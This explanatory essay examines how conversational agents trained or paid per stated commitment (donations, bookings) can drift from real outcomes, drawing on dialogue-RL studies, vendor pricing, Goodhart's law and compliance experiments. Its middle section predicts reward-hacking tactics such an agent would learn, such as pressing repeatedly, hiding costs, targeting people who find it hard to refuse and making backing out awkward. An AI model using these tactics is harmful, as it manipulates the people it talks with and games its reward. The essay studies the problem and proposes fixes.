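# Rewarding stated commitments rather than realized outcomes in conversational agents

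## What a stated commitment is and why an agent might be paid for one

Conversational agents are computer programs that talk with people in ordinary language, by text or by phone. Companies and researchers build some of them to get people to donate, buy something, book an appointment or keep a subscription. To improve such an agent, its developers have to score its conversations. They can give credit when the person agrees to act, or wait until the person does so. Scoring the agreement is quicker and cheaper, but it rewards the agent even if the person never follows through.

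Suppose a charity's agent chats with someone about Save the Children and asks for a donation, and the person types "I'll give $2". The developers count a success at that moment, though the money may come later or not at all. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026), in *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, built roughly this kind of agent. Their scoring gives credit for agreement itself, separate credit of equal weight for the amount donated, and a smaller penalty if the person goes back on their word.

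In the human conversations behind that agent, people often gave less than they had agreed to. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 online chats between pairs of paid workers. One worker in each pair tried to persuade the other to give part of their task payment to Save the Children. After the chat, each privately entered the amount they wanted to give. In the subset that the researchers annotated by hand, 236 people agreed during the chat to donate. Of these, 88 then gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had said, while 7 gave more. The donation came straight out of their pay right after the conversation, so they didn't need to find a card or post a form.

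### The terms

A *stated commitment* is something a person says in a conversation that they will do, such as pay, donate, buy or attend. The *realized outcome* is what the person later does and how it affects them. The definition includes the effect because a person can do what they said and still not benefit, as when someone says they will join a gym, pays for a year and never goes.

A *proxy reward* is a measurable signal that developers train an agent on, or that a customer pays for, in place of the result they want. For example, the statement "I'll give $2" is a proxy for receiving two dollars.

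The *keep rate* is the share of stated commitments that people carry out by the agreed time. In the Save the Children chats it was 126 out of 236, or 53%, if a reduced donation counts as a broken commitment. (The paper prints the 88 non-donors as 43%, which fits a total nearer 205. On that total the keep rate would be about 46%.)

An agent can get a high keep rate without being good at its job, by asking only people who were going to act anyway. So it helps to also measure *kept commitments per person approached*, which is the number of commitments people carried out divided by the number of people the agent spoke to, including those who refused. Suppose a cautious agent talks to 100 people and gets 20 commitments to donate, of which people keep 16. A pushy agent talks to another 100 and gets 50, of which people keep 20. The cautious agent has a keep rate of 80% and the pushy one only 40%,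 yet the pushy agent produced four more donations. It also led to 30 broken promises, compared with the cautious agent's 4. Which agent did better depends on how much harm those broken promises do, which neither measure captures.

Commitments also differ in how they come about. A patient who rings a clinic and asks for Tuesday morning has made a *volunteered commitment*, one that nobody had to ask for. If the clinic rings the patient, offers Tuesday and hears "fine", the patient has made an *elicited commitment*. Both look the same in the clinic's calendar. A *premature commitment* is one that a person gives before they have the facts or time they would want, and which they would often withdraw on reflection. Many elicited commitments are not premature. If the clinic explains what the appointment is for, mentions the cost and gives the patient a day to think, asking does no harm and may well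 help.

### How an agent learns to get a yes

Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The agent learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing what to say next given the conversation so far. In some systems the policy picks from a fixed menu of moves, and other software turns the chosen move into a sentence. Zeng and colleagues' agent has 27 moves. The menu in *DialogXpert* (2025), which covers the same charity task, includes proposing a small sum such as $1 or $2, asking why the person is hesitant, asking them to confirm they are ready to donate, and suggesting they give a bit more.

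The agent holds a conversation, receives a reward, and the training procedure makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely next time. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, write the quantity to maximize as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward after the agent's turn $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In their outcome-driven version every $r_t$ is zero except the one that arrives when the customer buys, or when the task is otherwise complete. That leaves a puzzle about which of the agent's earlier remarks earned the reward. *MIMESIS* (2026) handles it by comparison. The procedure runs a group of complete conversations on the same task, scores each against the group, and shifts the policy towards the replies in the conversations that came out ahead.

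This takes many conversations, and real people are rarely available for them, so developers use a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the human side. *MIMESIS* first trains the simulated user, then freezes it and trains the agent against it. In *TRACER* (2026), the simulated customer produces a reply and an intent score at each turn, and the conversation ends when the customer converts or drops out, or at the turn limit.

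A simulated customer exists only until the conversation ends. When a simulated patient says "Tuesday is fine," there is no later appointment to keep or miss. Unless the developers also simulate the following week, they can reward the agent only for something in the text, such as the patient's agreement.

Even the text of a dialogue can be misleading about what someone committed to. In a sample dialogue from Zeng and colleagues, the agent asks the simulated donor how much they would like to give. The donor replies by asking whether $2 would "feel comfortable for you today", which is something a fundraiser would say. The transcript labels this reply as the donor naming an amount, and the agent says thank you. A scorer that relied on the label would record a $2 pledge that the simulated donor never quite made.

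Jiang and colleagues also think simulated users are hard to build faithfully, and they propose training agents without them. A company releases the agent to real customers for days or weeks, logs the conversations and their results, retrains the agent on the log and releases it again. The agent then learns from real customers' behavior, but only from what they do before logging ends.

### Paying a vendor per yes

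The same incentive can arise without reinforcement learning, through the contract between the company that makes an agent and the business that uses it. Zocdoc, an American service for finding and booking doctors, sells medical practices a phone agent called Zo. Fierce Healthcare's *Zocdoc launches voice AI agent Zo to streamline bookings by phone* gives the trial price as $2 per successfully booked appointment. In its launch statement, Zocdoc (2025) described this as paying for "outcomes—not time or licenses", although a booking is a recorded commitment to the visit, which is the actual outcome.

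Other vendors define outcomes similarly. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists a resolved support conversation, a saved cancellation and an upsell among the results a client might pay for, and argues that such pricing aligns the vendor's incentives with the client's. How well it does so depends on when the result is measured. A "saved" customer has at first only agreed to stay, and may leave the next month. Sierra says it agrees on the criteria with each client beforehand, so a client could insist on measuring retention later.

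Intercom charges for some outcomes of its customer-service agent, Fin, on even weaker evidence. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom charges $0.99 for an "assumed resolution", in which a customer gets an answer and leaves without asking for more help. The charge applies even if the customer left annoyed, unless Fin detected the annoyance and passed them to a human. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help.

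A vendor on such terms has a reason to keep whichever script, prompt or model version gets the most countable events. If it does this month after month, it selects for versions that get people to say yes, much as a training procedure would. How much harm that could do depends on the setting. Zo answers incoming calls, and people who call a doctor's office usually want an appointment, so most of its bookings need little prompting. Zocdoc also plans outbound calls to remind patients of checkups and fill last-minute cancellations, where the agent would be the one asking for a commitment.

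### From interest to benefit

A series of events connects a person's first interest to any benefit that follows, and developers or paying clients can reward an agent for any of those events. For a medical appointment, the series looks like this.

| Link | What happens | When the clinic finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | The patient says a checkup sounds like a good idea | During the conversation |
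| Verbal agreement | "Yes, Tuesday at ten works" | During the conversation |
| Recorded confirmation | The booking appears in the calendar | Almost at once |
| Action | The patient turns up | Days or weeks later |
| Lasting benefit | Treatment starts and the patient's health improves | Months or years later, if ever |

*Gaps in the Outpatient Referral Cascade for Patients With Medicaid* followed 247,187 referrals, of which 69.2% led to a scheduled appointment and 54.1% to a completed visit. Roughly 78% of the scheduled appointments therefore took place. Patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) had 0.80 times the odds of getting an appointment and 0.71 times the odds of completing a visit, compared with commercially insured patients. Scoring a booking agent only on scheduled appointments would miss part of that gap.

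A reward for bookings can also overlook useful work. Abou Leila and Albanna (2026), in *Evaluating a Large-Scale Multi-Center Outreach Program for Appointment Booking and Patient Engagement*, studied a call center whose human callers made 548,089 calls for a hospital and its clinics. The calls produced 66,238 new bookings, which were the main measure, and the study did not assess attendance. In another 90,774 calls, the patient already had a follow-up arranged. Confirming this is useful, but a caller paid per booking would earn nothing for it. Such a caller would also have reason to neglect breast cancer screening, where about 5% of calls produced a booking, and concentrate on abnormal test results, where about 26% did. Abou Leila and Albanna favor a broader measure that counts confirmed follow-ups along with bookings.

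Some researchers do measure whether people act and whether they benefit. *AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence* tracked attendance at 15,515 appointments related to PrEP, medication that prevents HIV infection. Attendance was 66.1% among people who had interacted with an AI messaging tool and 53.9% among the rest. This was not an experiment, so the people who interacted with the tool may have been more likely to attend anyway. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* provides stronger evidence because it was a randomized trial. Over 76 days, 86.4% of patients under a system that included AI voice calls came for outpatient follow-up, compared with 72.6% of the control group. The researchers also measured cholesterol and, in an exploratory analysis, linked return visits to lower levels. A team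 can therefore measure action and some of the benefit within a few months, at least in medicine.

How good an agent looks depends on which link is measured. *SPAR* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a sales agent on 1688, a Chinese wholesale platform, with more than 200,000 merchants. The number of "high-intent" merchants grew by 35.8% and conversion rose by 15.8%, so the improvement in the early measure was more than twice as large. Because both rose, a company that measured only intent would still have been right to keep the agent.

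### Why designers choose an early link

The plainest reason to reward a commitment rather than an outcome is that the outcome may take too long to observe. Firms' experiments are often too short to capture results such as customer retention, so firms use early signals instead (Lal, Imbens and Hull, *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, 2026). Some outcomes are also rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of specialists from 15 online platforms, where participants gave the example of travel bookings, which people make so seldom that a platform needs other signs of intent. Long-term outcomes are also noisy and can be prohibitively expensive to measure (*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, 2023).

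An agent that almost never receives a reward during training has little to learn from. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026), a paper on sales agents, describes conversion as a sparse signal that appears only at the end of a conversation. Developers can add rewards for individual turns, but the paper warns that these may lead the agent to favor short-term gains over the sale.

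The result also depends on things the agent doesn't control. Intercom's *Building outcome-based pricing for Fin for Sales* explains why the company charges $10 per "qualified lead", a prospect who meets the client's criteria, rather than a share of closed revenue, which would be "the most value-aligned model possible". After Fin hands over a prospect, a human salesperson may give a poor demonstration or the prospect's budget may disappear, and Intercom does not want its fee to depend on that. It would also have to connect to every client's sales records and follow each deal to the end. Both objections are reasonable, but they apply less well to a donation or a doctor's visit, where fewer other people affect whether someone who agrees follows through.

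Companies sometimes charge for a commitment even when the outcome is not difficult to observe. Zocdoc charges practices a separate fee when a new patient books through its marketplace. It calls this a marketing fee, "not based on the visit outcome", although it may waive the fee if the patient cancels within 24 hours. Zocdoc chose to charge for the booking even though its dashboard shows each practice its completed visits, cancellations and no-shows.

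Early signals predict long-term results fairly well on online platforms. Most of the workshop's participants thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. There are exceptions, however. When Facebook switched off quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Similarly, an agent that pressed people to say yes could plausibly get more agreement at first but reduce their trust over time.

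The comparison also calls for care because the early signal that platforms find hard to beat is usually a short-run measure of the outcome they care about, such as this week's visits as a proxy for visits over six months. "I'll give $2" is a statement about a donation rather than a small or early one, so its value as a signal depends on what leads people to say it.

One remaining question is whether a stated commitment predicts the action, and perhaps helps cause it, since a promise can move a person to act. The other is whether it still predicts the action once developers have optimized an agent to obtain commitments. A high rate of kept promises before training does not answer the second question, because people made those promises to an agent that had not yet learned how to get them.

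## What theory predicts when the reward is a yes

An agent's conduct affects both whether people say yes and whether they act afterwards, but a reward for yeses takes account only of the first. A small model shows what follows from that. Let $p$ be the chance that a person says yes, and $q$ the chance that someone who has said yes goes on to act. Both vary from person to person, and both depend on the agent's policy, written $\pi$. Averaging over everyone the agent approaches gives

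$$Y(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[p(\pi)] \qquad\text{and}\qquad K(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[p(\pi)\,q(\pi)].$$

$Y$ is yeses per person approached, $K$ is kept commitments per person approached, and $K/Y$ is the keep rate.

Suppose the agent presses a little harder and gets 10% more yeses. If the keep rate falls by 5% of its value, kept commitments rise by 4.5%. If it falls by 15% of its value, they drop by 6.5%. The agent's reward rises by the same amount in both cases.

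Pressing can lower the keep rate just by persuading less keen people to agree. This doesn't reduce the number of kept commitments, $K$, because the people who would have agreed anyway still act. $K$ falls only if pressing drives away people who would have agreed and acted, or makes some of those who agree less likely to follow through, perhaps because they feel tricked.

Developers of a simulator may explicitly specify how an agent's conduct affects the customer. *IB-RL* (2026), a paper on dialogue agents, describes a simulated telesales customer whose state is three numbers, which each kind of agent behavior changes by fixed amounts. Offering verifiable evidence raises them by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.01. Pitching at length after the customer has said they are busy lowers them by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.10, so an agent trained there gains little from pressing in this way. By contrast, *Simulated Customers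 Never Walk Away* (2026) warns that a simulator that suppresses people's resistance to sales pressure will reward tactics that real customers ignore or punish. The predictions below apply where pressing raises $p$, whether among real people or only in the simulator.

### An invented example

Imagine two policies that each approach 100 people. One explains the request and asks once. The other presses.

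| | Informs and asks once | Presses |
|---|---|---|
| Yeses | 35 | 75 |
| Kept | 29 | 27 |
| Broken | 6 | 48 |
| Keep rate | 83% | 36% |

At a dollar per yes, pressing earns $75 and informing earns $35. At a dollar per kept commitment, informing wins by $29 to $27.

A developer might try to fix the first scheme by deducting a penalty $c$ for each broken commitment. The two policies then tie when

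$$35-6c=75-48c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\tfrac{40}{42}\approx 0.95.$$

Informing earns more than pressing only when the penalty is almost as large as the credit for a yes. When the penalty is half the credit, pressing still earns more, 51 to 32. Zeng and colleagues' smaller penalty would not be enough by itself in this example, though their credit for money donated also discourages empty promises. When $c=1$, a broken commitment earns nothing overall, which is the same as rewarding only kept ones.

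### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this collapse, and each could apply when an agent is rewarded for getting a yes.

Suppose a company tries 50 scripts and keeps the one that gets the most yeses. That script is probably better than average, but it was probably also lucky, so its later results will be worse than its test results. This is called regressional Goodhart, and it affects every imperfect measure. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization creates conditions in which the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. For example, a company that has seen people keep 83% of the commitments they make after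 one polite request knows little about how many they would keep after six requests.

Causal Goodhart is the most relevant variant. Ordinarily, a person's interest in the charity leads to both the yes and the donation. An agent that makes refusal embarrassing gets more people to say yes without making them more interested. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant give the possibly apocryphal example of a British reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A fundraising agent could do something similar by getting one donor to pledge $1 on five occasions.

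It doesn't follow that optimizing a proxy always hurts the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as $M=G+\xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. This fits commitments exactly, since the number of yeses equals kept commitments plus broken ones. They then ask what happens to $G$ as one selects for ever higher $M$. When both parts follow bell curves centered on zero,

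$$\mathbb{E}[G\mid M>m]\;\sim\;\frac{\sigma_G^2+s}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_\xi^2+2s}\;m,$$

where the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the two parts and $s$ is their covariance. If $G$ varies more than $\xi$, the fraction is positive and the goal keeps improving, even though its correlation with the measure fades to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign". They also construct a "strong" case, in which the discrepancy takes extreme values mostly when the goal is low, and there selection drives the goal to its minimum.

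Bell curves only roughly fit counts out of 100, but the condition is still informative. It holds when the available policies differ more in how many people keep their commitments than in how many break them. The two invented policies differ by 2 kept commitments and 42 broken ones, so they fail it badly. A set of polite scripts with slightly different wording might pass.

### Effort flows to what is measured

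Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how to pay a worker who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and writing.

For a conversational agent, the scarce resource is the conversation, because turns are limited and so is the person's patience. The agent can spend turns on closing, which means asking, reassuring and asking again. It can also spend them on informing, such as explaining the cost or checking that the person is free that day. Suppose the employer can measure closing exactly and informing not at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best commission on closing then reduces to

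$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ is the value of a little more closing and $B_2$ the value of a little more informing. The fraction, which comes from the agent's costs, is how much informing the agent drops for each extra unit of closing. If informing is valuable and closing crowds it out, the best commission is small and can even be negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a home contractor should get a fixed wage with no commission when the job is worthless without unmeasured work, such as attention to detail.

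A fixed wage works for people because they will do some work willingly and can follow instructions about how to divide their effort, but a reinforcement learner learns nothing from a constant reward. The nearest equivalents are a flat subscription for the vendor and, for the agent, a small weight on yeses alongside some other training signal.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends the multitask result to AI agents. In its model, an agent behaves as if each unmeasured quality had $(1-\lambda)$ of its true weight, where $\lambda$ is the degree to which the reward, rather than the designer's real aim, drives behavior. With $\lambda=0.8$, informing would count for a fifth of what it should. Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts too little effort into qualities the evaluation doesn't measure.

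Their model probably understates the problem for commitments, because each quality in it depends only on the effort devoted to that quality. In a sales conversation, explaining the cost can itself make the customer say no, so the agent has a reason to avoid the subject as well as to neglect it. A model in Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), fits commitments better. The measured output is $x=e_1+e_2$, but the employer values only $e_1$, and $e_2$ is manipulation. Strong pay for $x$ increases both. Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, the American bank where managers under tight sales targets opened accounts that customers didn't know about. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) links designers' mistakes of this kind to an older management phrase, "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

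### When a yes can stand in for the act

Medical researchers have long had a similar difficulty. A trial that waits for deaths may take many years, so researchers look for an earlier sign, such as tumor shrinkage, to use as a *surrogate endpoint*. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion for when this is valid. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must carry no further information about the true outcome. For commitments this means

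$$P(\text{act}\mid\text{yes},\pi)=P(\text{act}\mid\text{yes}),$$

and likewise for people who said no. The keep rate must be the same under every policy in the comparison. In the invented example it is 83% under one and 36% under the other.

Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, counting yeses might be a fair way to compare two greetings but a misleading way to compare making one request with making six. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because it keeps producing new policies, so a check on an earlier policy doesn't cover a later one.

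The criterion also affects what should count as a yes. Prentice discussed using "advanced" breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials. The definition had to be broad enough that women outside it faced minimal risk of death, yet strict enough that women inside it faced the same risk whether or not they had been screened. A developer faces a similar trade-off in choosing which replies to reward. Counting "Sounds good" includes nearly everyone who will come, but how likely those people are to come depends on how hard the agent pressed them. Requiring "Yes, Tuesday at ten, and I know it costs $40" gives a signal that depends less on pressure, but it misses some people who will come anyway.

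Improving a surrogate can worsen the outcome it stands for, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts the case of a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death, and won approval. Later trials found that it increased deaths. The pressing policy is a milder instance, because it produces more yeses but fewer kept commitments.

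Meeting Prentice's criterion doesn't show that the yes causes the act, either. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the two may share a cause. Motivated people may both promise and act, in which case getting more promises from the unmotivated would achieve nothing. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, considers the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One obstacle for commitments is that testing the criteria requires the outcome data that the surrogate was supposed to replace, although a company could test them on a random sample of conversations.

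### What an agent would learn to do

The model and these results together predict several habits. None requires the agent to intend anything, because training strengthens whatever tended to come before a reward.

An agent rewarded for a yes gains by asking early, because later rewards count for less and the person might leave at each turn. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn and a 5% chance of leaving at each turn, a yes ten turns from now is worth 36% of a yes now, so ten turns of explanation would have to nearly triple the chance of a yes to justify the delay. Asking often also raises the expected reward. If each request had an independent 20% chance of success, five requests would have a 67% chance of getting at least one yes. Real people get annoyed, so an agent will stop when another request loses more yeses than it gains, but its reward doesn't account for the goodwill lost by then.

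If the agent can earn credit more than once from the same person, its best strategy may be to lose progress and make it again. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, quotes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not punished for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. A fundraising agent could similarly get a yes, let the person waver, and earn credit for a second yes.

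The agent also has reason to ask for less, since a yes to $1 scores the same as a yes to $20. Making the request vague works even better, because almost anyone will agree that they would "like to help at some point", and nobody can show later that they broke that promise. The agent has reason to hide costs too. Mentioning a cancellation fee makes the remaining yeses firmer, but it lowers the score because fewer people say yes.

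When an agent is rewarded for yeses and it or its vendor can choose whom to call, they will favor people who find it hard to refuse. Suppose an obliging person has a 90% chance of saying yes and then a 10% chance of acting, while a careful person has a 50% chance of saying yes and then a 90% chance of acting. The careful person is five times as likely to end up acting (45% against 9%), but the agent will call the obliging person first.

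Once the person says yes, further conversation adds no reward and risks changing their mind. The agent therefore learns to say thank you and goodbye, skipping practical details that would help the person act, such as where to park. If the conversation has to continue, the agent learns to make it awkward to back out, for instance by saying that it has already told the team.

A person or program must also decide which replies count as agreement. If the scoring software counts "I suppose I could" as a yes, the agent can learn to elicit such replies without persuading anyone. A vendor that writes its own definition of a successful conversation can likewise benefit from making it loose.

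How far an agent acts on this incentive depends on its training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may not act on an incentive it has, for example because it had too little data or training. An agent limited to a fixed set of honest moves can't invent a lie, but it can still ask too early or too often.

### When the yes is the right target

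Promising may itself help people act. Let $b$ be the chance that a person acts without having said yes. Their overall chance of acting is then

$$b+p\,(q-b).$$

If $q-b$ is positive and stays constant as the agent gets more yeses, every extra yes adds the same amount of action, and rewarding yeses is exactly right. This holds even when most promises fail. If 36% of people act after a yes ($q$) and 5% would act unprompted ($b$), then 100 extra yeses produce 31 extra actions. A keep rate of 36% could therefore be a very good result for a charity.

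The pressing policy in the invented example also loses only narrowly. It gets so many more yeses that it would produce more kept commitments at any keep rate above 29 out of 75, or 39%. Pressing could halve the keep rate and still produce more of them. Objecting to rewarding yeses because people break more promises therefore requires evidence that the drop is that large, or that broken promises do harm of their own.

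Speed is another advantage. Prentice wrote that the main reason to use surrogates is that they allow smaller and shorter trials. A developer could reliably tell the two invented policies apart by their yeses after about 20 conversations with each.

Much therefore depends on whether $q-b$ is as large for the *extra* yeses as for the earlier ones. An agent's first yeses tend to come from people who were nearly ready to act, and making a promise may be enough to get them to do it, while its last yeses come from people who want the call to end. A company can test the effect of asking for a commitment by giving everyone the same information, asking a random half to commit, and comparing how many people in each half act. It would have to repeat the test as the agent changed.

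### Why paying for outcomes leaves some pressure in place

Rewarding an agent only for kept commitments removes the reward for vague requests, misread replies and insincere promises. It still rewards pressure that gets people to follow through. Carroll and colleagues describe an agent as having an incentive to influence anything on a causal path between its actions and its reward. When the agent is rewarded for a yes, that path runs through the person's thinking to their answer. Rewarding a payment instead extends the path through the days after the answer. The agent can then gain from a helpful reminder, but also from a guilt-inducing message or a cancellation page that is hard to find. Carroll and colleagues add that longer horizons can give a system more opportunities to manipulate.

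A third invented policy takes a card number early in the call and charges it immediately. It gets 60 yeses and 58 payments, but 40 of the people who paid would take their money back if they could. With a reward for each kept commitment, this policy scores 58 and the informing policy scores 29. Its keep rate is 97%.

To deal with this, the model needs another term, $v$, for what the action is worth to the person, which can be negative. If the aim is to benefit people, the quantity to maximize is $\mathbb{E}[p\,q\,v]$. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. By that definition, the gym member who pays for a year and never goes has been harmed. Developers cannot learn $v$ from payment records alone, but they could collect ratings from people after the result is in (hindsight feedback).

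### Waiting, taking back and penalizing

Developers who want to reward follow-through can delay the reward until the person acts, reward the yes and withdraw the reward if the person doesn't act (a clawback), or deduct more than the original reward if the person breaks the commitment. The table shows these options applied to the informing and pressing policies. The fourth column gives the number of people the agent must approach under each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

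| Reward | Informs | Presses | People needed per policy | Score is final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per yes | 35 | 75 | About 20 | In the conversation |
| 1 per kept commitment, paid late | 29 | 27 | About 7,900 | At the deadline |
| 1 per yes, clawed back if broken | 29 | 27 | About 7,900 | At the deadline |
| 1 per yes, minus 1.5 if broken | 26 | 3 | About 90 | At the deadline |

Waiting to see whether someone acts on a yes is worthwhile only if the result reveals something about what the agent did. Holmström's informativeness principle states that an extra signal is valuable for setting pay if and only if it adds information about the agent's actions. Applied to a yes and the action that may follow, this is in effect Prentice's criterion, stated in terms of when the later action adds information rather than when the yes is enough. If people follow through at the same rate whatever the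 agent does, waiting adds nothing and the developer may as well reward the yes. Otherwise, the reward should take account of follow-through, even though that information arrives late.

Late outcomes are also noisy, because people fall ill or lose their jobs. In Holmström's basic model, the incentive should be weaker when the measure is noisier, because a risk-averse vendor will want compensation for bearing the risk. A clinic could filter out some of the noise by comparing the attendance rate of patients the agent booked with that of similar patients its staff booked in the same week, since a snowstorm would affect both groups. Risk aversion doesn't apply to the software itself, where noise mostly increases the number of conversations needed for training.

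A clawback produces the same final totals as delayed pay, but it gives the vendor cash and the learner a signal straight away. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such an advance is safe. Give each state of the conversation a value $\Phi$, and add to the ordinary reward

$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(\text{new state})-\Phi(\text{old state}).$$

"Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, leaves the best policy unchanged. Here the ordinary reward is for the promised act itself, and $\Phi$ is 1 while a promise stands and 0 before it is made, after it is withdrawn and once its deadline has passed. The agent gets credit when the promise is made but always loses it again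 by the time the promise ends, so repeatedly getting promises that are then withdrawn earns nothing.

Because of the discount $\gamma$, the agent also receives a small penalty at every step while it holds the advance. If the clawback instead only took back exactly 1 at the deadline, an empty yes would still earn the agent a net reward, which is 0.64 with a discount of 0.95 per step and a deadline 20 steps away. The safeguard also fails if training stops before the deadline, since the agent then keeps the whole advance.

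The same problem arises in contracts with a short clawback window. With a 24-hour window like Zocdoc's, a vendor would lose nothing if a patient cancelled on the second day. Holmström similarly argues that short vesting periods (the wait before executives can cash in their shares) aggravate short-term thinking. He speaks favorably of accounts that hold pay in escrow and adjust it as information comes in.

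A penalty above 1 counts a broken promise as a harm in itself, beyond the missing donation. It also makes the two policies much easier to tell apart, because the 42 extra broken promises count directly. With a penalty $c$, the expected reward from a yes is $1-c(1-q)$, which is positive only when $q>1-1/c$. At $c=1.5$ the agent should seek a commitment only from people with more than a one-in-three chance of keeping it, and at $c=2$ the threshold is one in two.

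This penalty deters the agent from wearing down people who don't intend to act. It also gives the agent a reason to avoid people who want to act but may not manage to. If the penalty is heavy, the agent could raise its score by offering fewer appointments to groups such as the Medicaid patients in the referral study. A clinic that used such a penalty would need to check which patients the agent had stopped asking.

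## Experiments on whether a small yes leads to a larger one

An agent's first request can change how people answer its next one. Social psychologists have tested this since the 1960s, usually by getting people to agree to something small and then asking for something bigger. Most of these experiments measure whether people agree to the bigger request, and only some also check what people then did.

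### Soap questions and a billboard

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the first well-known experiments of this kind in 1966 as *Compliance without pressure*. In the first experiment, they telephoned housewives and asked each to let a few men into her home to list and classify all her household products. Among women who had received no earlier call, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few phone questions about their soap a few days earlier. This is the *foot-in-the-door* effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one.

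To test whether the women agreed because they trusted a caller they had heard from before, the researchers told a third group about the organization without asking for anything, and 28% of them later agreed to the visit. A fourth group agreed to answer the soap questions, but the caller said he was only signing people up and didn't ask the questions. In that group, 33% agreed to the visit.

The fourth group is the most relevant to rewarding an agent for a yes, because those women had agreed but done nothing. They came out 11 percentage points above the women who got no earlier call, while the women who answered the questions came out 31 points above. With 36 women in each group, chance could easily explain the 11 points. It could also explain much of the gap between agreeing and answering, so the experiment is only weak evidence that answering mattered more than agreeing.

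In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked homeowners to allow a large billboard about careful driving in their front yards. Two weeks earlier, a different person had asked most of the homeowners for something easier.

| Earlier request | Agreed to the billboard |
|---|---|
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
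| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |
| None | 17% |

Asking people to sign a petition on an unrelated subject nearly tripled agreement to the larger request, even though a different person made that request. Each group had between 19 and 25 people. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

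Textbooks tend to describe the 76% as people who had accepted the small sign. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a psychology teacher's close reading of the paper, points out that the figures include everyone who got the first request, even those who refused it. This makes the result easier to trust, because dropping the refusers would have meant comparing an unusually willing group with an ordinary one. Calculating an agent's results over everyone it approached avoids the same mistake.

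In both experiments, Freedman and Fraser measured only whether people agreed to the larger request. They didn't measure how many women would have opened the door to the men, or how many homeowners would have changed their minds when the billboard arrived.

### Agreeing first and hearing the cost later

A car dealer agrees on a price with a customer, then pretends to discover that the real price is $500 higher. Many customers go ahead anyway. Robert Cialdini and colleagues called this tactic the *low-ball* and tested it in three experiments in 1978. In the best-known experiment, they asked students to take part in a psychology study that started at seven in the morning. Some students heard the start time before deciding. Others agreed first, then heard the time and had a chance to back out.

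Of the 34 students who heard the hour late, 19 still agreed and 18 (53% of those asked) turned up. Of the 29 who heard it at the start, 9 agreed and 7 (24% of those asked) turned up. Among students who agreed, those who heard the hour late were also more likely to turn up, at 95% compared with 78%, though that comparison covers only 28 people.

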